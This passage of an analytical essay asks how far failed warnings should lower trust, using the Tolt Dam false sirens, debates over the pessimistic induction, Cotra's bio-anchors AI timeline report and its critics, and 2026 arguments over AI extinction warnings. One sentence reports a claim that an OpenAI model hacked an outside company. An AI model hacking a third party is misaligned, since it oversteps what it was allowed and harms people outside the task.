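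Residents seemed to have plenty of confirmation. Several sirens were sounding, and neighbours and town staff were leaving. Town officials had tried to reach Seattle, got no answer, and told their employees that the warning was real. Nautilus reports that Jim Ribail, later the mayor, telephoned the treasurer from a nearby city and heard the same thing. All of these signals came from the same short circuit, so ρ in the formula was 1, and any number of sirens and neighbours counted as a single source.

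The false alarms that followed had other causes. The review lists more than 15 incidents between July 2020 and March 2024, including silent sirens and mistaken reports, and Nautilus counts eight false alarms. In June 2023 residents probably heard a Girl Scout camp's siren. Seattle sent its own sirens a command to stop, which made them broadcast strange tones. Two months later a technician pressed the wrong button and set off a siren for about four seconds. In March 2024 the new system ran its weekly test two hours early because the software used the clock on a contractor's computer in Illinois.

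How much the first failure counts against the later sirens therefore depends on how broadly one describes its cause. Seattle replaced the faulty panel soon after the first alarm and had installed a new siren system by the end of 2023, so the short circuit was no longer a threat. But the new system was complicated too, and people were still working on it. The reviewers thought it would be nearly impossible to prevent more false alarms without simplifying it. A resident who asked only whether Seattle had fixed the panel would have trusted the new sirens too much. A forecaster who has corrected one mistake in an old method could also be trusted too much if the rest of the method is unchanged.

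The same failures are poor evidence against the dam's instruments, because none of the causes the review lists for the false alarms after 2020 involved them. In 1994 erroneous readings set off an emergency response inside Seattle's organisation, but the sirens did not sound. The reviewers concluded that the detection equipment had performed well and recommended keeping it. They also suspected that the false alarms had reduced trust in the dam itself, which independent engineers give about a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in any year. Mistrust spread similarly to reliable gauges in the aviation experiments.

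Residents responded less. In the Valley Record's *A Tolt Dam failure is unlikely, but not impossible* (2025), Ribail said that during three of the false alarms he went to the hill where people were supposed to gather, and nobody else came. Their disbelief was reasonable, because with two false alarms a year and one dam failure every 10,000 years, only about one unscheduled siren in 20,000 would be real. Most of the eight false alarms were brief or partial, so a full evacuation order would deserve more credence than that, but still not much.

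Residents also had some time to wait for confirmation. A flood from the dam would take at least an hour and a half to reach the town, and Seattle estimates that its staff could detect a failure, check it and begin notifying people within 7 to 13 minutes. But waiting is sensible only if someone reliable will tell residents whether the alarm is real. About 15 minutes after the sirens started in 2020, police and firefighters began telling people that the alarm was a mistake.

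While the sirens were off in 2024 and 2025, emergency managers planned to use phone alerts, broadcasts and other channels. The siren failures should hardly count against these channels, because the county sends phone alerts only after Seattle has reported a problem at the dam, so a faulty siren controller can't trigger one. A wrong judgement by Seattle's staff would affect both the sirens and the phone alerts. Seattle has since finished replacing the sirens. Seattle Public Utilities' *Tolt Dam Early Warning System* gives the new test schedule as once a year instead of once a week.

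### Discarded theories and present ones

Philosophers of science have a long-running dispute of the same form. Scientific realists hold that a theory's great success is a good reason to believe it is at least approximately true. In "A Confutation of Convergent Realism" (1981), Larry Laudan replied with a list of once-successful theories that scientists now reject, including the crystalline spheres of ancient astronomy, the medical theory of the four humours, phlogiston as the substance released in burning, and the ether through which light was thought to travel. Laudan thought one could find about half a dozen such cases for every successful past theory whose central terms we still think refer to real things.

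What philosophers call the pessimistic induction is the argument that today's successful theories are probably false because most successful theories of the past turned out to be false. Anyone who rejects a new predicted date for AI because the old ones failed is reasoning the same way.

One reply, from Peter Lewis in 2001, is that success could be a reliable test of truth even if most successful theories of the past were false, because the base rate of true theories may have been low. Suppose that 95% of true theories succeed and only 5% of false ones do. In an early period when only 1% of proposed theories are true, about 84% of the successful ones will be false. If the share of true theories later rises to 50%, only 5% of the successful ones will be false. The test is the same in both periods, and the early failures are to be expected when true theories are rare. Finley's tornado forecasts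 likewise had many false alarms because tornadoes are rare.

In "Realist Ennui and the Base Rate Fallacy" (2004), P. D. Magnus and Craig Callender took the point further, arguing that nobody knows the share of true theories among all the candidates. Without that share, realists can't infer truth from success, pessimists can't infer falsehood from Laudan's list, and neither side can win with a general argument about science as a whole. Magnus and Callender recommended debating particular theories instead, for example by asking whether the evidence for atoms is good.

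Marc Lange replied, in a 2002 paper on what he called the turnover fallacy, that a few questions with rapid turnover can fill the list of failures. In a science with ten questions, scientists might have answered nine correctly at the first attempt and discarded twenty theories on the tenth before reaching the current one. Twenty of the thirty theories they had ever held would be false, yet at least nine of the ten they now hold would be true. To support pessimism about current theories, the historical evidence would have to show that, at most points in the past, the majority of accepted theories were false.

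### Which replies help a forecaster

Lange's reply also applies to forecasts, but it defends only some of them. Over sixty years, a person who always says "five years" can fail twelve times, while a person who says "a hundred years" cannot fail once. Twelve of their thirteen forecasts would then have failed, although only one of the two people was wrong. So the list of failed AI dates exaggerates how wrong the field was at any one time. Most of the computer scientists in the 1972 survey, for instance, were right not to expect human-level AI within twenty years. But the reply doesn't defend somebody who says "five years" today, because that person belongs to the group whose forecasts fail and are replaced quickly.

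The base-rate reply also applies here. If AI in 1960 had almost no chance of reaching human level within twenty years, even a well-informed warning would probably have been false. A similar warning today deserves more credence if the chance has risen since then. The reply doesn't establish that it has, so the forecaster has to show this from evidence about present systems, which is the kind of particular argument that Magnus and Callender recommended.

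Some realists answer Laudan by pointing to what survived from the discarded theories, such as the equations for light that physicists kept after giving up the ether. Similarly, a forecast can get the date wrong and still be useful. Recording Simon's chess forecast simply as false treats it like a forecast of something that never happens, and omits that it came true two doublings late, which a listener needs to know to correct the next forecast.

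Past failures are also weaker evidence against a forecast of a single event than against a scientific theory. Scientists can reject a theory about heat while keeping one about planets, so their history contains both successes and failures. Human-level AI can arrive only once, so if ten people predict ten different years for it, at least nine will be wrong, however skilled they are. Until it arrives, every predicted date that has passed will have been wrong, whether the arrival is one year away or a thousand.

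Before the event, a listener should therefore expect to see a record of nothing but failures regardless. The record's only evidence about when AI will arrive is how long the wait has been. Twenty failed predictions for dates between 1960 and 2000 show that AI had not arrived by 2000, as would a single failed prediction for 2000. The other nineteen are evidence only about the people who made them and anyone who still reasons as they did.

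## A method that failed and was used again

For almost forty years, forecasters have predicted when human-level AI will arrive by comparing computers with the brain. They used the same method with different data and got different dates, so their record helps show whether a failed prediction should count against the forecaster or the method.

### From a brain to a date

In the basic method, the forecaster estimates how many operations (elementary steps of arithmetic) a brain performs per second, extrapolates the falling price of computing power, and finds the year in which a computer at a given price will match the brain.

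In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec used the retina, the part of the brain whose computations scientists understood best, to estimate that the whole brain performs about 10¹³ (ten trillion) operations per second. He expected supercomputers to reach that speed by about 2010, and they did in 2008, according to Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). In 2001 the inventor Ray Kurzweil used an estimate 2,000 times higher and calculated that a $1,000 computer would match the brain in 2023.

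If computing power per dollar doubles every 18 months, a tenfold error in estimating the brain's computing power moves the forecast date by only five years. But the method also assumes that a fast enough computer will soon lead to a mind, and that assumption failed. Moravec's hardware forecast was nearly right, yet human-level AI did not arrive in 2010.

Yudkowsky, like most lists of failed AI dates, gives 2010 as Moravec's date for human-level AI. Some commenters on the essay think this misreads Moravec's book. In one passage they quote, Moravec predicts only that the necessary hardware would cost $10 million before 2010 and $1,000 by 2030. In another, he predicts "human equivalence in 40 years", which would mean 2028, though one reader thinks this is also about hardware. If 2028 was Moravec's date for human-level AI, the prediction has not failed yet, and it is close to what many forecasters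 now expect.

### Cotra's six anchors

In September 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, posted *Draft report on AI timelines* (Cotra, 2020), now usually called the biological anchors report. It estimates when someone will be able to afford to train "transformative AI", meaning AI that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra asked readers not to share the report's charts widely because its conclusions did not yet reflect Open Philanthropy's institutional view.

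Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022), a review on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes the method. Cotra started from an estimate that the brain performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, which could be a hundred times too high or too low. She assumed that AI would use computation a tenth as efficiently as nature does, so it would need 10¹⁶. A Japanese supercomputer could already do 10¹⁷, so by Moravec's reasoning human-level AI should have existed.

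Cotra's main correction was to count the computation needed to train an AI, which is far greater than the computation needed to run it. Nobody knew how much computation it would take to train a human-level AI, so she used six biological comparisons, or anchors, and gave each a weight.

| Anchor | What it assumes training will take | Operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The computation one brain does while growing up | 10²⁴ | 5% |
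| Neural network, short horizon | Training a brain-sized network on tasks lasting minutes | 10³⁰ | 20% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same, with tasks lasting hours | 10³³ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same, with tasks lasting years | 10³⁶ | 15% |
| Genome | Training a network with about as many adjustable numbers as the human genome holds | 10³³ | 10% |
| Evolution | All the computation by animals' nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

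Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains that the remaining 10% covers the possibility that all six anchors are far too low. The highest anchor is 10¹⁷ times the lowest. Some of the estimates are very rough. The evolution anchor, for instance, treats every animal that ever lived as a nematode worm.

Cotra then estimated when somebody could pay for the training. In 2020 a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ operations, so training at the medium-horizon anchor would have cost ten quadrillion dollars. She expected the price of computation to halve about every two and a half years, and spending on the largest training run to reach $1 billion by 2025 and then double every two years. She assumed that more efficient training algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years.

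Combining all this gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, rounds the median to about 2050. According to *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, the report's chance of transformative AI by 2036 ranged from 2% under its conservative assumptions to 45% under its aggressive ones.

### "The trick that never works"

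Yudkowsky's essay is an imaginary conversation with Moravec, Kurzweil, Open Philanthropy and others. Its subtitle calls the method "the trick that never works". He argues that the date of human-level AI depends on three things: how much computing power people have, how much they know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph the first, but they know too little about the other two to get a date from it.

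Yudkowsky argues that comparing the resources of brains and computers would also justify absurd forecasts. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive when engineers can supply 20 watts to a computer, because computers and brains use energy so differently. Yudkowsky thinks they use computation just as differently.

Alexander illustrates the objection with a Victorian scientist who notices that the Moon travels through space and concludes that ships will do so once they are as big as the Moon. Extrapolating from the largest ship of 1858, the scientist predicts spaceships in 2052. Alexander fudged the numbers to match Cotra's year, which he says was easy.

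Yudkowsky treats Moravec's failure as weaker evidence against Cotra than his subtitle suggests. He accepts that a line of reasoning sometimes has one flaw and works once somebody fixes it. A new version therefore deserves a hearing, and the failure of a different argument justifies only a scepticism that evidence can overcome. But he thinks each new user of the method fixed the wrong thing. Moravec estimated the computation needed to run a brain, someone in about 2006 estimated the computation needed to evolve one, and Cotra estimated the computation needed to train one. All of them assumed that they could use a biological quantity to estimate how much computation AI would need.

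Yudkowsky also cites Platt's law, a half-serious rule that every forecast puts AI thirty years away, as Cotra's median roughly did. Yudkowsky had a failed forecast too. In 1999, as a teenager, he wrote that the most realistic date for self-improving AI was 2020. He asked readers not to treat that failure as proof that nobody could do better.

### What had changed in the method

*Biological Anchors* reports a reply to the comparison with watts from Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's chief executive. He would take a forecast based on power use seriously if AI improved steadily as it used more power, if it were starting to master tasks such as vision as its power use approached the brain's, and if there were no better measure. He thought computation met these conditions. This is a good reply to the charge that any quantity would do, because it shows that computing power is a relevant measure.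 It does not show how much computing power human-level AI needs.

Cotra's report already addressed the point about knowledge. Someone with enormous computing power and no idea how to build a mind could, in principle, rerun evolution until a mind appeared. Learning how to build one means finding a way that takes less computing power, which the report counts as progress in algorithms. The forecast therefore depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve.

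Karnofsky also disagreed that the report's resemblance to Moravec counted against it. He then expected transformative AI around 2060, and he thought 2010 to 2020 was impressively close for a 1988 forecast about a technology nobody knew how to build. Whether Moravec's forecast was a failure depends on what it is compared with. It was wrong about 2010, but if human-level AI arrives by 2060, it will have been closer than a 1988 forecast that human-level AI was centuries away.

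The evidence for Platt's law was mixed. Matthew Barnett plotted a collection of past forecasts and found that the standard trend line fitted the law poorly. The fit improved after he dropped every forecast later than 2100, a cutoff he admitted was arbitrary, and the median forecast was then 25 years away, compared with 32 for Cotra's. Alexander found it suspicious that four of the six anchors gave dates within twenty years of 2050, given how uncertain the inputs were and how many other forecasters had also settled on about 2050.

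In 2022 Alexander thought the report deserved some weight, but it barely changed his mind because he had already expected AI at about that time. He also noticed a weakness in Yudkowsky's case. Moravec had predicted AI too early, which suggested that Cotra's date might be too early as well, whereas Yudkowsky had to argue that it was too late. Cotra soon agreed that her date was too late, and that year moved her median up to 2040.

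### The parameter that was wrong

Alexander returned to the report in February 2026 in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Alexander, 2026). By then Alexander had helped to write *AI 2027*, and so had a stake in early dates being right. Alexander credits Cotra with foreseeing that AI would improve mainly through scale, and with coming close on the growth of spending and the price of computation. Progress since 2020 did come largely from building giant data centres. But Cotra's headline date looked about twenty years too late.

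The retrospective draws on John Crox's 2025 comparison of the forecasts with data from Epoch AI. Crox was checking Tom Davidson's 2023 update of Cotra's model. The update added the possibility that AI would speed up AI research, but most of the criticisms apply to both versions. The table shows annual growth. The forecast for computation is inferred from the other two figures in its column.

| | Forecast | Epoch AI's figures |
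|---|---|---|
| Computation in the largest training runs | 2.8 times | 3.6 times |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3 times | 3.0 times |
| Both together | 3.6 times | 10.7 times |

Algorithms account for about three-quarters of the shortfall, measured in doublings. Over ten years, growth of 1.3 times a year gives a 14-fold gain, while growth of 3 times a year gives a 59,000-fold gain.

A simplified version of Cotra's calculation uses only the medium-horizon anchor, with her prices and spending. If algorithms halve the computation needed every two and a half years, the training becomes affordable in about 2040. (Her full median is later, partly because she also gave weight to more expensive anchors.) If algorithms instead become three times as efficient each year and nothing else changes, the training becomes affordable in 2030. Davidson's model also gave 2030 when Crox put Epoch AI's figures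 into it.

Cotra had based her rate of algorithmic progress mainly on one study of image-classification programs, by Hernandez and Brown. They found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, the best program of 2012, halved about every 16 months. Cotra lengthened this to two to three years because she thought progress on a transformative AI would be slower than progress on a narrow test. Even the original 16 months would have been too slow, giving about 2036 in the simplified calculation.

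Later research found that measured progress can differ tenfold between easy tasks and hard ones. Matching AlexNet had become easy, while the most advanced models were attempting tasks that were barely possible. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, who had helped Cotra with the report, described a similar pattern in chess while defending her approach in 2021. Modern chess programs could have won the 1995 computer championship with about a fiftieth of the winner's computing power, though modern hardware would have helped far more. But better programs mattered much more for reaching the 2015 standard, because the old ones could not be scaled up that far.

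Cotra had warned readers that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model. The blogger Nostalgebraist pointed out this weakness at the time, but mainly to support a different complaint, that the report relied on hardware getting ever cheaper.

In his 2022 review, Alexander missed how much the model's forecast depended on algorithmic progress because he changed several inputs at once instead of one at a time. The median moved only from 2052 to about 2065. Faster algorithmic progress brought the date closer, while other changes, such as lower spending, pushed it back. These changes partly cancelled out, so the model seemed robust.

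### Does the corrected model rescue the method?

Alexander thinks that correcting one or two numbers would have given a forecast that still looked valuable six years later, so most of the blame lies with the inputs. His judgement depends partly on other forecasts, because transformative AI has not arrived and the retrospective's standard is that 2030 "matches the current vibes". Forecasters' dates moved by years in both directions during 2025 and 2026. The growth rates are firmer evidence because they come mostly from what companies did. They show that Cotra's inputs were too low, but they can't show that 10³³ operations would be enough.

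*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, an online reply, disputes the whole verdict. It argues that rough estimates work when each guess is off by a factor of about two, because some errors cancel, but fail if one guess has nothing to do with the answer. Averaging that guess with others only hides the problem. The reply treats the nematodes as a sign that the process generating the anchors had lost touch with reality. Alexander had defended the anchors by pointing out that removing the extreme ones hardly changes the result. The reply compares this defence to trusting an economist who balances the chance of the Second Coming against the chance that aliens will bring advanced technology.

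The reply is right that cancelling errors are no evidence of a sound method. But the extreme anchors together had only 15% of the weight, and Cotra needed some upper bound on the compute that training could require. The more serious worry is that the neural network anchors, which had 65% of the weight, are untested because no one has yet trained a transformative AI.

Alexander and the reply also disagree about whether the field took the kind of new direction Yudkowsky expected. The reply counts the 2024 arrival of reasoning models as such a shift. It estimates that GPT-5 used at most about ten times as much training computation as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had used about a hundred times as much as the one before. Alexander considers reasoning models too small a change to explain the error. One commenter on the reply agrees with him, arguing that long answers soon cost more than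 hiring a person. Yudkowsky also suspected in his essay that enlarging the exact GPT design would stop helping not far beyond GPT-3. The retrospective judges that bigger models have mostly kept improving as predicted.

According to the reply, Cotra was wrong and Yudkowsky was right. But Yudkowsky declined to name a median, so only Cotra's forecast can be scored in full. Yudkowsky did get the direction right, and he gave a reason for it.

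According to the reply, Daniel Kokotajlo has praised Cotra's model and replaced its biological anchors with his own estimates of the computation needed. Such a forecast no longer depends on the brain comparisons, but it still depends on the growth rates and on the assumption that enough computation will produce the AI.

### Which way to move the date

Moravec's forecast, the method's best-known failure, was too early. On the usual reading, he allowed 22 years for something that has now taken at least 38, an error of at least 0.8 doublings. Cotra's forecast, the most careful version of the method, now seems to have been too late. Her median was 32 years, and if transformative AI arrives in 2030 it will have taken ten, an error of −1.7 doublings.

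Using the record to correct Cotra's date would probably have made it worse. Suppose that in 2020 a listener had applied the last section's correction for shared bias, using only Moravec's error up to then as evidence and assuming that Cotra had the same bias. The median would have moved from 2052 to about 2059. But Cotra had already corrected the best-known cause of Moravec's error, which was leaving out the computation needed for training, and there was no reason to expect her remaining errors to lean the same way.

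Yudkowsky makes a related point, that doubt about a forecast is a reason to spread the probability more widely, which raises the chance of both early and late dates. His character Humbali argues instead that anyone unsure of an early date should move it later, because a later date expresses less confidence. Yudkowsky answers that a median 50,000 years away would then be very humble, yet it implies about 99% confidence that AI won't arrive in the next thousand years.

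Suppose the wait for transformative AI has a median of 32 years from 2020 and is as likely to be half that long as twice that long. A standard deviation of 1.2 doublings gives the report's 10% chance by 2031. Someone who trusts the method less might widen it to 2 doublings. The median stays at 2052, but the chance by 2031 rises to 22%, and the chance of still waiting in 2100 rises from 14% to 25%. For anyone preparing for transformative AI, doubling the chance in the first eleven years may matter more than any change in the median.

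To move the median as well, a listener needs a reason to think the forecast is too early or too late. Yudkowsky's reason was that researchers would keep looking for cheaper ways to build AI than the one whose cost Cotra had estimated. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had two more years of data than Cotra and guessed that algorithms would improve faster than she had assumed. He also called the model overconfident because it used single values, rather than ranges, for quantities such as the rate of algorithmic progress.

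## The argument over today's AI warnings

Cotra and Yudkowsky argued about when powerful AI will arrive. Many people now also warn that it may then kill everyone, and this claim became a major news story in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a junior researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that AI developers sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within ten years above 10%. Critics soon replied that people had heard similar warnings before.

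### The case for discounting

In *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, the political scientist John Mueller (2026) argues from the history of failed alarms. He starts with a British prime minister who declared after the First World War that the next war would wipe out European civilisation. After the Second World War, H. G. Wells wrote that the end of everything we call life was close, and the diplomat Joseph Grew thought war with the Soviet Union "as certain as anything in this world". In 1979 the political scientist Hans Morgenthau said that the world was moving towards nuclear war and that nothing could prevent it. Mueller thinks the alarmists then turned to Japan, China and terrorism, and were left with AI when those fears subsided.

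Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) has a similar list, including overpopulation, pollution and global warming, and suggests that demand for technological apocalypses far exceeds supply. But it concedes that each prediction has its own reasoning, which people should evaluate separately.

Wells, Grew and Morgenthau spoke as if they were certain, so they deserved to lose nearly all their credibility as forecasters. Their failures count against Hubinger only if he is likely to be repeating their mistake. Grew was judging the intentions of governments, whereas Hubinger is judging how future AI systems will behave. But they may share an audience, and if newspapers and readers pass on the most frightening forecasts, the famous forecasts on any subject will mostly be exaggerated. That is a reason to start with low credence in any frightening claim in the news, but it doesn't replace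 examining the argument for the claim.

Mueller's list, like the scorecards of AI dates, contains only failures. It could not include a correct warning of human extinction, because nobody would be left to add it.

Mueller thinks today's alarmists are cagier than Morgenthau, because those who gave a 10% warning can boast that they were "90 percent right" if people are still here in ten years. The boast would be empty, since a sceptic who had said 0.1% would have a better score. But Mueller is right that a quiet decade would hardly hurt the warners' credibility. A listener who at first thought the 10% and 0.1% estimates equally likely to be right would still have 47% credence in the 10% estimate at the end of the decade. A 10% warning already implies that the disaster probably won't happen, so this is not a trick, but it does make waiting a poor way to test the warning.

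Some critics cite failed predictions from elsewhere in the technology industry. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, written for the campaign group Pull the Plug, recalls that Bill Gates promised in 2004 to eradicate spam within two years, and that Elon Musk said about fifteen years ago that a man would walk on Mars within ten. Jones thinks that AI companies use warnings as advertising, because a product that could end the world must be powerful. Gates's mistake about spam is relevant to predicted dates for AI only because executives in both cases gain by making their technology sound momentous. That incentive applies less clearly to Coxon, who had given up his job.

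The science writer Philip Ball accepts that Coxon and Hubinger are sincere but doesn't think working in the industry makes them reliable. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, Ball (2026) calls Hubinger's figure "plucked out of thin air". When CNN asked Coxon how AI could cause extinction, he pointed to an OpenAI model that had hacked an outside company. Ball thought anyone could have made up that story without inside knowledge. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball adds that the warnings aren't new. The philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, and Stephen Hawking gave similar warnings, yet journalists showed little interest in where the claims came from.

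Ball's objection to where the number came from is stronger than his objection to the industry's record. If nobody can explain how a forecaster reached 10%, a listener should give the number little credence even before any false alarm. But a listener who gives Hubinger's estimate 20% credence, and would otherwise put the chance at 0.1%, still ends up with a chance of about 2% over ten years, which is high for the death of everybody. The article's introduction says that most predictions by people in AI have been wrong, but one of Ball's main examples, a hope that AI could eliminate all disease in a decade or so, has not reached its deadline. And the fact that people have repeated a warning since 2014 does not make it false.

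Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the *New York Times*, had made the charge more directly at a conference in late 2024. He said AI safety advocates had a "crying wolf problem" because "systems keep being released and keep not ending the world", and that people were starting to discount their predictions.

Roose's remark is partly about how the public responds, and the attention that warnings get doesn't support that part. According to Fortune (2026), Coxon's post drew more than 100 million views within days. A nearly identical resignation post by Jan Leike of OpenAI had drawn 6.1 million in May 2024, and another from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about one million in two days. Attention has not fallen steadily with repetition. But people can read a warning without believing it, and Coxon's came after a summer of AI incidents that would have made any warning more newsworthy.

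### Cautions and failed predictions

Roose's remark also implies that somebody predicted those systems would end the world. The best-known warnings of 2023, an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training and a short statement on the risk of extinction, gave no date for a disaster. Geoffrey Hinton said in 2023 that AI smarter than people would arrive in 5 to 20 years, so its absence won't prove him wrong before 2043.

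Some safety groups asked for strict rules on models that turned out to be harmless. In 2023 a non-profit called The Future Society recommended audits and possible withdrawal for a class of models starting at 10²³ training operations, although companies had already released larger ones. Critics can fairly point to the burden of such a rule, but a group can propose a precaution without predicting that every model it covers will cause a catastrophe.

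Scott Alexander's *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, published on Astral Codex Ten, gives the example of a patient who wants to try an experimental drug. The doctor advises against taking 100 mg because nobody knows if it is safe. The patient takes it anyway and is fine, then takes 250 mg and 500 mg without harm, although the doctor advises against going higher. By now the patient thinks the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg, and dies. Alexander concludes that if an event will happen eventually, warning that it may happen now doesn't count as a failed prediction.

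That goes slightly too far. Suppose the doctor thinks that the smallest fatal dose is equally likely to be any of ten steps, the first four of which are 100, 250, 500 and 1,000 mg. The patient starts with even odds between the doctor's view and the view that the drug is harmless at any dose. After three safe doses, the patient's credence in the doctor's view should fall from 50% to 41%. But if the doctor is right, the smallest fatal dose must be one of the seven remaining steps, so the chance that the next dose kills has risen from 5% for the first dose to 5.9% for the fourth.

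How far false alarms should lower credence depends heavily on how confident the warner was. Alexander compares a theory that Vladimir Putin has a 2% chance of using a nuclear weapon each time the United States gives Ukraine a new kind of arms with a theory that the chance is zero. Someone who starts with even odds between the two should lower the first only to 48.5% after three new weapons and no nuclear strike.

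By contrast, an invented pundit called Penny Panic says before each election that there is a 90% chance the winners will abolish democracy. A listener who thinks this almost impossible, but trusts Penny as much as their own judgement, starts at 45%. After three terms in which democracy survives, the listener should put the chance at 0.09%. Alexander's defence of caution therefore works for people who warn of a 2% chance, but not for those who warn of a 90% chance.

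### Why honest warnings usually fail

Under the cost–loss rule, if a wolf attack is a hundred times as bad as a run to the pasture, the villagers should run whenever the chance of an attack is above 1%. A lookout should therefore shout even when the chance is just above 1%, though about 99 in 100 of those shouts will be false alarms. A lookout who has never raised a false alarm is probably waiting too long to shout.

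Treating one unfulfilled warning as a disgrace encourages people to keep quiet about risks. Someone who sees a 5% chance of harm has little to gain from mentioning it, since the harm will probably not happen and the reputation for alarmism will last. The first warning then comes only when the danger is obvious.

The shepherd and the neighbours may also have different stakes. If an attack would be a hundred times as bad as a false alarm for the shepherd, but only ten times as bad for each neighbour, shouting at a 5% chance of attack is worthwhile for the shepherd but not for the neighbours. They could reasonably stop coming, and would then also miss the shouts that were worth answering. The shepherd can avoid this by saying how likely an attack is.

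Failed warnings are also weak evidence against an uninformed warner who gives low probabilities, and they are weaker at 2% than at 20%. It takes about 34 failed 2% warnings to halve the odds that the warner, rather than someone who said zero, is the informed one. The remedy is to score all of a warner's forecasts, including those about ordinary events. If an informed forecaster gives 70% to things that others would put at 50%, about eight such forecasts are typically enough to double the odds that the forecaster is informed. People who warn about AI disasters could earn or lose trust through forecasts about next year's models, long before anyone learns whether they were right about the disaster.

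### Harms that people prevented

A successful warning can look like a false alarm afterwards. In the 1990s programmers warned that many computers stored only the last two digits of the year and would fail when 1999 became 2000. They spent more than a decade repairing the software, and governments spent billions. The United Nations set up a centre to coordinate the work, and Russia and the United States cooperated so that faulty early-warning systems would not start a nuclear war. On 1 January 2000 very little went wrong, and many people decided that the fuss had been pointless.

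The formula for a failed warning should use the probability of disaster after the repairs, not before them. Suppose an expert put the chance of serious computer failures at 90% without repairs and 5% with them. Once the repairs are done, both the expert and a sceptic would expect a quiet New Year, so it is almost no evidence for either. Testing the expert's claim requires looking at computers that nobody repaired.

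Mueller's history of the Cold War has the same problem. He approvingly quotes a *New York Times* editorial arguing that society can restrain a dangerous innovation once it decides to. If governments avoided nuclear war partly because they were afraid of it, the people who frightened them were not simply wrong. This defense doesn't work for Morgenthau, because he said that nothing could be done. It works better for *The Fate of the Earth*, a 1982 bestseller on Mueller's list, which said the choice was between destruction and getting rid of the weapons. But governments kept many of the weapons and the world survived, so the book was at least wrong that these were the only two options.

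Anyone whose warning doesn't come true can claim that the warning prevented the disaster. That claim deserves credit only if people took a particular step and there is reason to think the step would have stopped the harm. People often cite OpenAI's delay in releasing its GPT-2 model in 2019 as an example of a false alarm. The company feared misinformation and similar misuse, not extinction. It later released the model, so it can't claim that withholding it prevented the harm, though the delay did give the company time to study the risk.

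### Does the danger rise with time?

Alexander's defence of repeated caution relies on his stated premise that some events must happen eventually and become more likely as time passes. In his view, an old man will die, a large enough dose will poison, and AI will at some point be powerful enough to be dangerous. He does not think elections work this way, which is why repeating Penny's warnings doesn't make them more likely to be right.

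The hazard rate is the chance that an event happens in the next period, given that it hasn't happened yet. If the rate is known and constant, like the chance of a six on a fair die, past periods without the event don't change the chance for the next one. If it rises in a known way, like the chance that an elderly person dies within the year, the event is more likely in the next period than it was in the last. If nobody knows the rate, each period without the event is evidence that it is low.

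Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for Open Philanthropy, applies the third idea to AI. Davidson asks what a person should think about the arrival of artificial general intelligence who knows little more than how long researchers have been trying. As Epoch AI explains, the basic model treats every calendar year as one trial with the same unknown chance of success. The forecaster chooses a probability for the first trial and then updates on each failure. In the simplest version:

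**chance of success next year = 1 / (1/*f* + *n*)**

Here *f* is the chance the forecaster gave to the first year, and *n* is the number of years that have failed. Counting from 1956, when the field began, 70 years will have failed by the end of 2026. Someone who started at even odds should then give 1 in 72 for 2027, while someone who started at 1 in 300 should give 1 in 370. The same 70 failures cut the first person's estimate by a factor of 36 and the second's by only about a fifth, for the same reason that a failed 90% warning counts for much more than a failed 2% one.

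Davidson's central estimate was about an 8% chance that AGI would arrive by 2036, and other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1% to 18%. He also tried counting trials in researcher-years or computation instead of calendar years. This matters a great deal because both have grown so quickly that a recent year contains many more trials than 1957 did.

The table compares four assumptions for an event with a 2% chance in the first year. In the last row, the forecaster doesn't know the chance of success per unit of research, and the amount of research doubles every ten years.

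| Assumption about the hazard | First year | After 20 quiet years | After 40 | After 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known and constant | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Known, doubles every 20 years | 2% | 4% | 8% | 16% |
| Unknown and constant per year | 2% | 1.4% | 1.1% | 0.9% |
| Unknown and constant per unit of research | 2% | 4.2% | 5.8% | 6.5% |

In the last row, every failure lowers the estimated chance per unit of research, but the number of units per year grows faster than that estimate falls. The yearly chance therefore rises, though at this growth rate it can never pass 6.7%. So Alexander can be right that the danger has risen even if a sceptic is also right that the long wait is evidence of difficulty.

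To justify a steeper rise than this, a forecaster needs evidence of how close the event is. Davidson deliberately left most of that evidence out of the method. Someone who knew only the field's age and size could not tell whether today's systems can barely add or can do original mathematics, which makes a large difference to what is likely in the next few years.

Alexander's premise also assumes that the event will happen. In the comments on Astral Codex Ten, one reader asked when a person who wrongly believes something is inevitable should give up that belief, and another answered with an example. Suppose you are 99% sure that an event will occur in the next 1,000 days and think that, if it does, it is equally likely to fall on any of them. After 990 days without it, you should give about even odds that it will never happen.

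The chance that the event happens the very next day, though, rises from about 0.1% at the start to 5% by day 991, because the remaining probability is spread over only ten days. After many false alarms, a person can therefore be much less sure that the event is coming and much more worried about tomorrow. This works only if there is a known last day. Nobody knows one for AI, so confidence should fall more slowly and the next-day chance should rise less sharply.

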